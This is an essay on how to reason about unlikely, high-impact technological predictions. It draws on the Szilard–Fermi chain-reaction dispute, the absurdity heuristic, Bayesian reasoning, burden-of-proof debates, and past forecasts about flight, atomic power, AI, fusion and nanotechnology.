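# Scepticism and engagement: how to treat unlikely but high-impact technological futures

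## What does it mean to take a strange technological possibility seriously?

Some predictions about technology describe unprecedented events, such as a single bomb destroying a city or a machine becoming more capable than the people who built it. Many of these predictions are probably false. A few would matter enormously if true, because they concern transformative technology (technology that would change human life about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) or a catastrophe of similar size. Epistemology and decision theory address how a careful person should treat such claims, and psychologists and historians contribute by studying how people respond to warnings. Advanced artificial intelligence is the main current case. Nuclear energy is an earlier one, documented well enough that we can follow the argument over it almost day by day.

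In January 1939 physicists in America learned that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron strikes it, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany in 1933, saw that if each split released more neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. He wanted physicists outside Germany to keep such results private, and he asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to raise this with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" and that he and Rabi then went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said, "Well, 10 per cent." Rabi replied that ten per cent is "not a remote possibility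 if it means that we may die ...". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds of dying, he would get excited about it.

The dialogue comes from one participant, who recounted it on tape some twenty years later, so its exact wording should be treated with some caution. The disagreement itself has better support. *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 article by the historian Weart, describes a letter of 2 February 1939 in which Szilard raised the idea of secrecy with Frédéric Joliot, head of a rival team in Paris. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about the same research without mentioning secrecy. Later retellings have made the story neater. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book about the dangers of AI, Fermi reconsiders after Rabi's reply. Szilard remembered no such moment, and said that he and Fermi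 differed from the first day and continued to differ.

Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both thought they were being conservative about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought it conservative to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Both uses of the word are reasonable, since careful scientists claim no more than the evidence supports, and careful engineers build bridges for loads that will probably never cross them.

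### Credence, conduct and attention

Fermi's ten per cent is a credence, meaning how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rabi disputed what Fermi had concluded from the figure about how to act, not the figure itself. How to act depends on the probability, but also on the stakes and the drawbacks of taking precautions. Szilard saw his quarrel with Fermi the same way. The historical paper *Fermi and Szilard* quotes his remark that "there was rarely any disagreement" between them on scientific or technical matters, and that they differed from the start over "principles of action".

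Whether a claim is worth examining at all is also a separate question, and it usually comes first. In London in the mid-1930s, Szilard tried to interest British physicists in a chain reaction in beryllium. Patrick Blackett told him he would "have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England". Weart notes that the British were right to doubt the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. Beryllium is stable, and it had looked promising only because a published value for the mass of helium was wrong. But the case against beryllium was not evidence about the elements that were still untested. Szilard also wanted to hire someone to go through all ninety-two elements one by one, and he found no enthusiasm for that either. He had not quite reached uranium when the news of fission arrived.

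Scepticism, then, can mean low credence, such as Fermi's. It can also mean suspended judgement, where a person thinks the evidence too thin for any firm probability. An advocate of action can hold that view. In October 1939 Szilard asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite, and told its research director that physicists could not say much about a chain reaction in uranium and graphite until they had measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. (The company declined to lend.)

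To dismiss a claim is to refuse to examine it, whatever credence one gives it, if any. Five days after that meeting, a new government committee on uranium heard Szilard's case. By Szilard's account, the Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, told the physicists that it was naive to expect a new explosive to make much difference to defence, that a new weapon usually takes two wars to prove itself, and that morale wins wars anyway. These points might have been true of weapons in general, but they had no bearing on how many neutrons uranium emits. The physicist Eugene Wigner politely remarked that, if Adamson was right, perhaps the Army's budget could be cut. Adamson told them they could have their $2,000, though he showed no sign of believing in the idea.

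### Degrees of engagement

Engagement means giving a possibility time or resources, with or without believing in it. It comes in degrees, and each degree tends to take more time or resources than the last.

- **Entertain:** think through what would follow if the claim were true. Szilard did not get even this far in 1932, when he read H. G. Wells's novel of atomic war, *The World Set Free*. It impressed him, but he took it as fiction and did not ask whether such things could happen. He began to ask in September 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford had called talk of atomic power "moonshine".
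- **Investigate:** spend effort to find out. In early 1939 Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March, once the equipment was ready, he and Walter Zinn needed a single afternoon to see that fission does release neutrons.
- **Prepare:** make arrangements that can lie unused if the danger turns out to be unreal. The February letter to Joliot was of this sort. It explained a telegram that Szilard might or might not send later, depending on what the experiments showed.
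- **Act:** give something up, or change course, before the question is settled. That spring Szilard and his allies held back finished papers. In August he drafted the letter about uranium that Albert Einstein signed and sent to President Roosevelt.

People can take a possibility seriously without going as far as taking precautions, and they can also give up on it later. In December 1938 Szilard had given up on the chain reaction because he could not make it work, and he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent on it. He cancelled the request by telegram in January, after he heard about fission. Fermi investigated as hard as anyone but resisted the precautions. He set up his own experiment to look for the neutrons, and a year later he measured how strongly carbon absorbs them. When Szilard proposed keeping the carbon figure secret, Fermi lost his temper.

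### How a sceptic can engage without contradiction

A person can work on an idea they think is false without being inconsistent. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan explained why in 1977 by separating two ways of appraising a theory. To accept a theory is to treat it "as if it were true" (Laudan, quoted in *Scientific Promise*, 2026). To pursue it is to develop it, draw out its consequences and test them. Scientists often pursue theories that are, in Laudan's words, "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". They have to, because a new theory has had less testing than an established one, and it would never get any if researchers worked only on theories they already accepted.

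*Theory Pursuit* (Whitt, 1990) describes how, for most of the nineteenth century, many chemists used John Dalton's atomic theory in their research while declining to accept it. Edward Frankland refused to be a "blind believer" in atoms but intended to keep using the theory "as a useful ladder". *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) cites a similar point by the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin, that someone who doubts both a hypothesis and the evidence for it can still find in the hypothesis "a stimulus for further work".

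That leaves open which unlikely ideas deserve the effort. Laudan's answer was that it is rational to pursue a research tradition whose theories are solving problems faster than its rivals'. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan’s Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised that rule with reference to the dispute over cognitive science. The rule seems to give little help with a possibility so new that it has no rate of progress to compare.

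An older answer, from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, fits such cases better. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) he advised that if one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, the quick one should go first, even if it seems a good deal less likely, because what matters is the knowledge gained for the time, money and thought spent. In a passage that Nyrup discusses in his doctoral thesis, Peirce wrote that if a man claimed he could turn lead into gold, he would reply that he had no time to make gold. By the same reasoning, refusing to investigate can be defensible if the refusal rests on some estimate of what the investigation would require and what it might yield. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) develops Peirce's idea into a general method of weighing an inquiry's expected gain against the resources it needs. In their account,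 the inquiries with the best return are those that yield a great deal of knowledge whatever the result, such as the search for the Higgs boson. The neutron experiment of March 1939 was of this kind, since it took a gram of rented radium and an afternoon's work, and either result would have been worth knowing.

Laudan's distinction, however, concerns work done for the sake of knowledge, so it covers investigating a possibility but not preparing for it or acting on it. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, point out that whether pursuit is rational depends on who is pursuing what, and for which goals. Their examples include nuclear weapons. Developing them produced evidence for nuclear physics, but one might still think it wrong to develop them. Preparing and acting need a practical argument about harm and cost as well as a scientific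 one. Szilard's wish to "assume that it would happen" was practical in this sense. He made the assumption only to choose precautions and went on testing it as a physicist, so it did not amount to acceptance.

### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever has to decide does not yet know whether the possibility is real. There are four ways it can turn out.

| | People heed it | People ignore it |
|---|---|---|
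| **The possibility is real** | Precautions have a chance to work, though people may choose the wrong ones. | The harm finds nobody ready, and the loss can be as large as the danger itself. |
| **The possibility is not real** | Time, money and credibility go on a danger that was never there. | Nobody loses anything, and attention stays free for other matters. |

The errors are in the top right and the bottom left, and Szilard's career includes something close to each. He pursued beryllium, a false lead, for years, but this did little harm. The failure of his secrecy plan did more. Joliot's team declined to join and in April 1939 published an estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission, after which official research programmes began in Britain and Germany. The team thought a bomb was many years off if it was possible at all, doubted that every laboratory would keep silent, and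 feared losing credit and funds to those who published first. A year later, secrecy partly succeeded. Columbia kept Fermi's carbon measurement private, while German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war, and a stronger claim would be hard to defend.

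The usual way to compare the two errors is to calculate the expected value of each choice, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a house is worth £200,000 and has one chance in a thousand of burning down this year. The expected loss is 0.001 × £200,000, or £200. If insurance costs £250, an owner who buys it is £50 worse off on average. Most owners still buy it, and reasonably, because losing the house would ruin them, which is worse than £200,000 of ordinary losses. If it would be as bad as £500,000 of ordinary losses, the expected loss is £500, twice the premium, so insurance is worth buying even for an owner who is 99.9 per cent sure that her house will not burn down.

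Rabi's reply took this form, pointing to the size of the loss without disputing Fermi's probability. This does not mean that every precaution was worth taking, because the probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile (its action threshold) also depends on how burdensome it is.

### Why "low-probability" is often in dispute

Insurers can estimate the risk of fire by counting past fires, but in 1939 there were no past nuclear chain reactions to count, so much of the argument was about the probability itself.

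Some of the trouble was that it was unclear which claim the probability applied to. Fermi's ten per cent, as Szilard recalled it, covered the release of neutrons and a resulting chain reaction. A bomb needed further conditions. If someone gave the chain reaction a probability of 0.1, and a usable bomb a probability of 0.2 once there was a chain reaction, the probability of a bomb would be 0.02. Yet a broad claim can be more probable than any particular version of it. Fermi, Joliot's team and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr all doubted that a bomb was near, and Weart judges the French "entirely correct" about the atomic bombs physicists then imagined, which would have used tons of natural uranium. The bombs of 1945 used either a rare form of uranium, which nobody in early 1939 had seriously thought of separating in quantity, or plutonium, which nobody had yet discovered. The doubters were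 right to give the natural uranium design a low probability, but that probability was a poor guide to whether there would be a bomb of any kind.

Small differences in the measured number of neutrons per fission mattered too. Fermi later said that a slightly higher or lower figure might have made the difference between a possible chain reaction and an impossible one. The Columbia groups estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible, while the French estimated between three and four. The true value is about 2.5. Optimism also misled people. That summer Fermi and Szilard were inclined to think they had shown that uranium in water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visitor, George Placzek, explained why it would not.

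The outcome also did not settle whether ten per cent had been a good estimate. The neutrons turned up within weeks, but one-in-ten events do happen, and a single case cannot separate a sound figure from a careless one. Peirce thought such prior likelihoods "mostly merely subjective" and advised against giving them much weight except in extreme cases. People tell this story because the possibility was real, which also limits what it can show. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* explicitly declines to draw a rule about every remote possibility from it. Szilard was just as determined about beryllium, and there the sceptics were right.

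## Is strangeness evidence that a prediction is false?

Szilard's beryllium scheme sounded far-fetched to British physicists, and it was wrong. Most people have come across plenty of ideas like that, and many deal with them using the absurdity heuristic, the rule of thumb that what sounds absurd is false and needs no examination. People who follow this rule dismiss ideas because they think them unlikely.

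### The case for automatic disbelief

In 2009 the computer scientist Nick Szabo defended people who laugh at futurists. His main reason was that automatic disbelief saves them from "chasing many red herrings". Anyone can invent an outlandish prediction in a minute, but checking it may take a specialist weeks, so a person who examined every one would have time for little else.

Szabo suggested several tests that take less time than a full investigation. One is to ask why nobody has done an easier version. If people want to live permanently on structures at sea, as seasteading proposes, why don't communities already live on cruise ships? (A commenter replied that one does, on a ship called *The World*.) Szabo also asked whether the futurists had proposed a cheap early experiment, whether their exponential curve might flatten, as the growth of world population did after about the 1960s, and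 who earned a living from the belief. Unlike laughing at strange predictions, these tests help distinguish between them.

He also argued that people can imagine a nearly infinite number of untestable theories, so the chance that any given one is true is about zero. In 2009 he counted artificial intelligence among these untestable ideas.

### Yudkowsky's case against it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the heuristic in a 2007 essay, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes at length in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. Yudkowsky accepted that the rule often works, but described three circumstances in which it misleads people. Sometimes we know the underlying law, and it contradicts the surface impression. Most objects fall, but anyone who can calculate how fast they fall can also calculate that a helium balloon will rise, and should trust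 the calculation. Sometimes the contrary evidence is abstract, and people can't bring themselves to consider it. His example was research finding that extra spending on medicine has no net effect, which people reject because everyone knows that medicine cures. And sometimes the forecast is so long-range that familiar patterns no longer hold. He thought that, over fifty years, the future usually turns out to be "absurd" by the standards of people at the start. In 1913 Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for selling shares in a radio telephone company, partly because he had made the "absurd" claim that the human voice would cross the Atlantic before many years.

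Yudkowsky did not conclude that anything might happen. He wrote that, as far as anyone knows, no twentieth-century event violated the conservation of energy, a law known by 1850. A commenter pointed out that nuclear reactions do violate the 1850s version, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. The commenter called this a nitpick, but it matters here because the revision covers atomic power, which Rutherford called moonshine.

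Yudkowsky's boldest claim was that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic had done "worse than maximum entropy", meaning worse than spreading belief evenly over the possibilities. People would have done better, he argued, to say "I don't know". Commenters objected that he had selected his examples from things that looked absurd and then happened. A fair test would take all the predictions people made in, say, 1900, including the absurd ones that failed. Researchers have since tried to measure such records. One commenter also distinguished between lowering a claim's probability somewhat because it seems implausible on the surface, which is surely justified, and calling it "absurd" to mean that its probability is below one in a hundred, or one in a thousand. The second judgement is much stronger, and surface implausibility alone cannot justify it for claims about the distant future.

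We can work out what Yudkowsky's historical claim requires by using a common scoring rule, which penalises forecasters by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Confident mistakes therefore receive large penalties. Suppose someone gives 1 per cent to each of ten absurd-sounding predictions, and one comes true. Using natural logarithms, the total penalty is 4.7, nearly all of it from the single miss. Someone who says "I don't know" and gives each prediction 50 per cent gets a penalty of 6.9, and someone who gives each 10 per cent gets 3.3. The overconfident doubter still does better than the agnostic, and does worse only if more than about 15 per cent of the predictions come true. If "absurd" means one chance in a million, that threshold falls to about 5 per cent. So Yudkowsky's claim holds only if a fairly high share of absurd-sounding predictions come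 true or doubters treat "absurd" as practically impossible. It also depends on what "I don't know" means, since spreading belief evenly over a hundred possible futures gives each of them only 1 per cent.

### When one may stop at "that is absurd"

Alexander wrote his essay after making fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper that he described as the height of One World Trade Center and the length of Ireland. A reader was uneasy about the mockery, and Alexander wondered whether he had fallen for the absurdity heuristic himself.

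His defence was that every argument eventually relies on dismissing something as absurd without proof. If he had calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget, he would still have been assuming that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. If he had then researched Saudi construction costs, he would still have been assuming that nobody was hiding a revolutionary building technique.

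Alexander thinks that in conversation one may stop arguing at the first point the other side accepts. Hardly any of his readers believed in Neom, so a joke was enough, but it would not have been in a real dispute. When he was young, a friend recommended a book of studies that claimed to prove extrasensory perception. He looked for rebuttals and found only ridicule, which gave him no arguments to weigh.

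For someone thinking alone, with no other side to consult, Alexander offers only parts of what he calls "a mediocre answer". He suggests keeping a record of predictions, because if things you give a 1 per cent chance happen a third of the time, you stop thinking about them too soon. He also suggests reconsidering when someone you trust brings you facts, occasionally checking something thoroughly even though you are sure of it, and asking why the claim came to your attention. If you wonder for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, you can dismiss the idea at once. Neom needed slightly more thought, because a government proposed to spend $500 billion on it, and Alexander had to explain why a government would do that for an absurd project. He found an explanation in the ruler's character and his subjects' fear of dissent, though he admits that he generally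 hates arguments from motive.

His last question shows the flaw in Szabo's argument from numbers. A theory picked at random from an endless number of theories is almost certainly false, but the chain reaction was proposed by a physicist who could name the measurement that would show whether he was right, so it was not a random pick.

In another essay, *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, Alexander looks at experts who have quietly adopted the heuristic. A security guard at a shop that is almost never robbed learns to ignore every noise. He is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but a rock bearing the words "there are no robbers" could replace him. On a volcanic island with a one in a thousand chance of eruption each year, advisers who always answer "no" build up a better record than colleagues who read the signs and sometimes raise a false alarm. The rulers promote the first group until nobody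 is left to notice when the lava changes. Alexander adds that such experts can make others overconfident. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that nothing will happen hears "no" from several of them and becomes 99.999 per cent sure, although they were only using the same rule of thumb.

*Rock is Strong*, a reply to that essay, points out that an answer that is almost always right is sometimes all anyone wants. That seems fair for the shop, where a missed robbery is a modest loss, but not for the volcano, where a missed eruption would be far worse.

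### Putting numbers on strangeness

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, lets us say how much strangeness should count. In the form given in *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, it works with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

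Suppose that 1 in 100 strange predictions comes true, and that experts check a detailed case for one of them. Such a case passes 80 per cent of the time if the prediction is true and 5 per cent of the time if it is false. Out of 10,000 such predictions, 100 are true, and 80 of those pass. The other 9,900 are false, and 495 of those pass. So 80 of the 575 predictions that pass, or about 14 per cent, are true.

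A prediction that passes the check is fourteen times as probable as it was before, but still about six times as likely to be false as true. One that fails drops to about 0.2 per cent. Strangeness is fairly strong evidence against a prediction, but the starting figure of 1 in 100 already accounts for it. Someone who hears that a prediction has passed and answers "but it's absurd" is mistakenly counting its strangeness twice.

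The figures are invented, and changing them changes the answer a good deal.

| Share of strange predictions that come true | True ones that survive | False ones that survive | Probability after surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 1% | 45% |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 40% | 2% |

We can also run the rule backwards to find what someone must believe to reach a given conclusion, which *Reverse‐Bayes methods* recommends when the starting odds are controversial. A sceptic who wants to stay below 1 per cent after a prediction survives the check must have started below about 1 in 1,600, or must believe that the check is uninformative. An advocate who wants to get above 50 per cent must start above 1 in 17, or show that false predictions survive less than 1 per cent of the time. *The Bayesian audit* similarly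 tries a range of starting probabilities on published research to see how far the verdict depends on them.

Expert checks vary in quality. If experts reject every strange prediction without examining it, true predictions fail the check as often as false ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a rejection doesn't change the odds. Alexander's guard has this problem. If experts instead accept any well-presented case, passing the check is weak evidence, because some arguments are more persuasive than they are sound.

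The 80 and 5 per cent in the example are conventional rates for a statistical test. *Too True to be Bad* applies them to a hypothesis with a starting probability of 4 per cent, and finds that one positive result still leaves odds of 1.5 to 1 against it. Human judges may do worse. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, five groups of five experts judged whether 25 findings from social and behavioural science would hold up when other researchers repeated the study, and classified 84 per cent correctly. If they were equally accurate on true and false findings, the likelihood ratio would be about 5, which would raise the probability of a prediction from 1 per cent to only about 5 per cent.

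This kind of research also gives a rough idea of how well surprise predicts that a finding is false. The lay participants in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) gave lower odds to findings that surprised them, but their forecasts contained very little information about which findings would hold up. Their pooled forecasts were that every study would replicate, and they were right about 40 per cent of the time. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* reports that more surprising psychology findings held up less often, though one of its statistical tests was inconclusive. Strangeness was a much better guide to Daryl Bem's nine studies claiming to show precognition, where *Replications in Comparative Cognition* describes the sheer implausibility of the effect as the clearest sign that it would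 not replicate. None of these studies concerns predictions about technology, but they suggest that a clash with well-tested physics is much stronger evidence against a claim than a feeling of surprise.

### Extraordinary claims and the burden of proof

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in 1979. A version of it follows from Bayes' rule, because a claim with lower starting odds needs a larger likelihood ratio to become probable. Raising a probability of 1 in 100 to an even chance takes a ratio of 99, and starting from one in a million takes a ratio of about a million. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* explains that when two treatments do equally well in essentially identical studies, it may still be reasonable to accept one and regard the other as unproven.

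Very low starting odds can make evidence almost irrelevant. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* discusses critics of Bem who, for illustration, gave parapsychology a starting probability of 10⁻²⁰. A statistically significant result at the usual threshold multiplies the odds by at most 20, to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The only question left is then whether such a low starting probability is justified.

The maxim also leaves open which claims are extraordinary. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, draws on David Hume's argument against miracles to conclude that a claim is extraordinary only if a mass of evidence supports its exact opposite. By this test, it is extraordinary to claim that a released stone will hang in the air, because people have watched countless stones fall. Those observations don't make it extraordinary to claim that a heavier-than-air machine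 can fly, because the machine has an engine and wings. The distinction is useful because a claim can be new without contradicting any observation. But Deming takes it too far in arguing that earlier failures no longer count against a cold-fusion experiment if even one parameter has changed. That would let anyone dismiss a record of failure by making a small change. A claim can also be unlikely from the start because most claims of its kind fail.

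Karnofsky (2021), then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, uses that idea in *Forecasting transformative AI* to explain the reaction "that's too wild". When somebody says that their start-up will be the next Google, he suggests, we doubt it because a huge number of start-ups exist and almost none become Google. Past start-ups are the reference class, the set of cases whose success rate gives the starting probability, and the founder has to show what makes this one different.

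Karnofsky applied the same test to his own claim that this century has a 15 to 30 per cent chance of being the most important in history, mainly because of AI. He first counted centuries, which gave a starting probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, or far lower if civilisation lasts for billions of years. He then argued that the present is unusual enough to justify about 1 in 1,000, and admitted that this was still roughly a hundred times lower than his estimate. By Bayes' rule, closing that gap requires a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430, or a hundred times more if the starting probability is 1 in 100,000. Much of the argument is therefore about which starting probability to use, before any detailed look at AI.

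The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, draws the opposite lesson from Sagan's maxim. He directs it at effective altruists, whose movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of them expect very high risks of human extinction or very rapid growth from AI, and Thorstad argues that a few suggestive considerations cannot support claims of that size. One of his examples is the economist Robin Hanson, who gave substantial weight to the idea that secret groups, on Earth or beyond it, explain some UFO reports. Thorstad asks why the same reasoning would not also establish ghosts and Bigfoot. This is a good test for any strange argument, because if reasoning would also establish ghosts, many of the claims it accepts will be false. But his detailed cases are UFOs and Japanese monetary policy, which illustrate the standard without showing that the claims about AI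 fail it. Karnofsky also accepts the maxim, but denies that his claim is as extraordinary as it sounds.

Extraordinary evidence may also be more common than the phrase suggests, as the essay *Strong Evidence Is Common* argues. The odds against a particular lottery number winning can be millions to one, yet readers rightly believe a newspaper that reports it won. Szilard and Zinn's afternoon in the laboratory also produced evidence of this strength.

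People who invoke the burden of proof often place it on whoever makes the positive claim. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, reject that rule because anyone can reword a positive claim as a negative one. They place the burden on whichever side is initially less probable given what the relevant experts agree on, and they allow it to shift. Doubters of human-caused climate change could once reasonably ask for more evidence, but scientists supplied it and the burden passed to the doubters. Pigliucci and Boudry treat separately the cases where one error would do far more harm than the other. Their approach works well for flying saucers, where most astronomers agree. It helps less with transformative AI if Karnofsky was right in 2021 that no established field of experts studied the question.

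Scientists disagree about how strictly to judge unlikely claims, even when a field of experts exists. In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?*, Shiffrin, Matzke and colleagues (2021) debate a report that honeybees can add and subtract. Richard Shiffrin, who does not study animal cognition, found it hard to believe. Jonathon Crystal pointed out that bees had already shown many surprising abilities, so the claim looks less extraordinary to someone who knows about those abilities. Shiffrin would publish unlikely results fairly readily but apply a strict standard before accepting them, much as Laudan separated pursuit from acceptance. E.-J. Wagenmakers objected that false claims are almost impossible to dislodge once published, and that they lead other researchers to waste effort following them up.

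### "That is science fiction"

Resemblance to fiction counts against a prediction only if novelists are more likely to describe things that never happen than things that do. They may be slightly more likely to, since they choose ideas for the plot. Suppose they had described 70 per cent of the strange predictions that fail and 60 per cent of those that come true. Learning that a prediction appears in a novel would then lower its probability from 1 per cent to just under 0.9 per cent. H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war was no evidence that atomic bombs were possible, but it also gave readers very little reason to doubt them. The objection is stronger when people believe a prediction only because of a novel or film, but the problem then is that nobody has offered any evidence for it.

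Vivid detail is a better reason for suspicion than strangeness. Each detail added to a story lowers its probability, just as a bomb was less probable than a chain reaction alone. But names, motives and a sequence of events also make a story easier to picture than a bare statement, so it can feel more likely. People who rate a detailed story as more probable than a plainer one it contains are making a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Pigliucci and Boudry similarly argue that the more kinds of entity a theory assumes, the lower its initial probability, because it has more ways of being wrong.

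In 2021, Karnofsky gave transformative AI about a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. If it did, he gave at least a 50 per cent chance that humans as we know them would soon cease to be the main force in world events, and if that happened, at least a 50 per cent chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying his minimum figures gives about a one in six chance that all three happen. The galactic civilisation sounds most like science fiction and is the least probable part, but finding it laughable is not a reason to doubt that transformative AI will arrive.

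## How have strange predictions about technology turned out?

Starting from the success rate of past predictions requires finding out what that rate is, but most people who argue about it offer famous cases instead. Believers cite eminent scientists who called something impossible shortly before somebody did it, and doubters cite predicted inventions that never arrived.

### Two famous dismissals

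Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his day, wrote in the September 1901 magazine article *Is the Airship Coming?* that the answer depended first on "whether we are to make the requisite scientific discoveries". The article is best remembered for its prediction, quoted in Futility Closet's *Down to Earth* (2009), that the first successful flying machine would be a watchmaker's work and would "carry nothing heavier than an insect". Newcomb wrote about flight again in another magazine on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

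One of his arguments in 1903, according to a newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, was that if an inventor enlarges a machine without changing its design, its weight grows with the cube of its length. Wing area grows only with the square, so a machine twice as long weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area to hold it up. The law is correct, but it applies to enlarged copies of a single design, and the Wrights were free to change the structure and the engine.

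Newcomb also asked how a pilot would land, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024). He argued that speed keeps the machine up, so "once he stops he falls a dead mass". He saw that the pilot could stay aloft at a lower speed by tilting the wings upwards, but he treated the extra air resistance as a problem, even though it helps a pilot slow down to land. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had already landed gliders about two thousand times in the 1890s. Newcomb also imagined a speed of several hundred feet per second, but the Wrights' machine flew at under fifty.

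He claimed less than the retellings suggest, though. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes his strongest statement, that "no possible combination of known substances", machines and forces could make a practicable machine for flying people long distances. He was wrong about what known forces could do, but in a sentence from the 1903 article that Today in Science History quotes, he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would find natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than a bird.

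Ernest Rutherford had a better argument in September 1933, when he told the British Association that hopes of getting power from the atom were moonshine. The remark spread by cable, and Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported it in New Zealand within two days. Rutherford was discussing experiments in which a new accelerator fired protons at atoms. Nearly all the protons missed the nuclei, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. A post on the physics blog Backreaction (2011) compares getting power this way to running an engine on antimatter made at the CERN laboratory, and calls his judgement "perfectly reasonable" in context. It also cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford understood the potential of nuclear energy better than the remark suggests.

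Rutherford was right about the proton beam, but wrong if he meant that no nuclear reaction would ever yield useful power. Nuclei repel protons but not neutrons, which have no electric charge. In 1933, though, nobody knew that neutrons could sustain a chain reaction in uranium.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), part of which appears in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke distinguished failures of nerve from failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, a person has the relevant facts but won't accept where they lead. Clarke accused Newcomb of this, because George Cayley, Octave Chanute and others had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. In a failure of imagination, a person reasons correctly from the known facts but makes no allowance for decisive facts that are still undiscovered. Rutherford's remark fits this description,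 at least if he meant it broadly.

People can detect a failure of nerve at the time by checking whether known facts already permit a technology, as a reader of Chanute could have done in 1903, but they can't look up facts that nobody has discovered. "Something unknown might make it possible" is as true of perpetual motion as it is of the chain reaction, so on its own it shouldn't make anyone much more confident in a prediction.

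### Expectations that failed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He had some grounds for this, since a program he had built with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic. But such well-defined problems turned out not to be representative of human work, and in 1985 machines still struggled to recognise a cup or cross a cluttered room. Simon and Newell had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years later than they had predicted.

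Cheap fusion power has disappointed people for longer. Fusion joins light nuclei together, as happens in the sun, and in 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of its energy within two decades. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had probably produced fusion, and the laboratory's director, John Cockcroft, said he was 90 per cent confident. They withdrew the claim within months. Two years later Clarke, who had criticised Newcomb harshly, imagined factories using cheap fusion power to extract metals from seawater, perhaps before the end of the century. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers had delivered, though the lasers had drawn far more than that from the grid. No power station yet sells electricity from fusion.

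Eric Drexler's forecast is harder to judge. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by placing reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, objected in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control a reaction. He argued that the fingers would be too fat to fit and that atoms would stick to them. In a published exchange in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and the ribosomes that build a cell's proteins already assemble molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon chips, and asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use instead.

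Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since living cells show that some molecular machines can build others. Smalley's question about chemistry was harder to answer, and calculations could not settle it. A National Academies panel reported in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict what such systems might achieve, and recommended experiments. Forty years after the book, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. This is evidence against predictions that one would arrive soon, but weaker evidence that assemblers are impossible.

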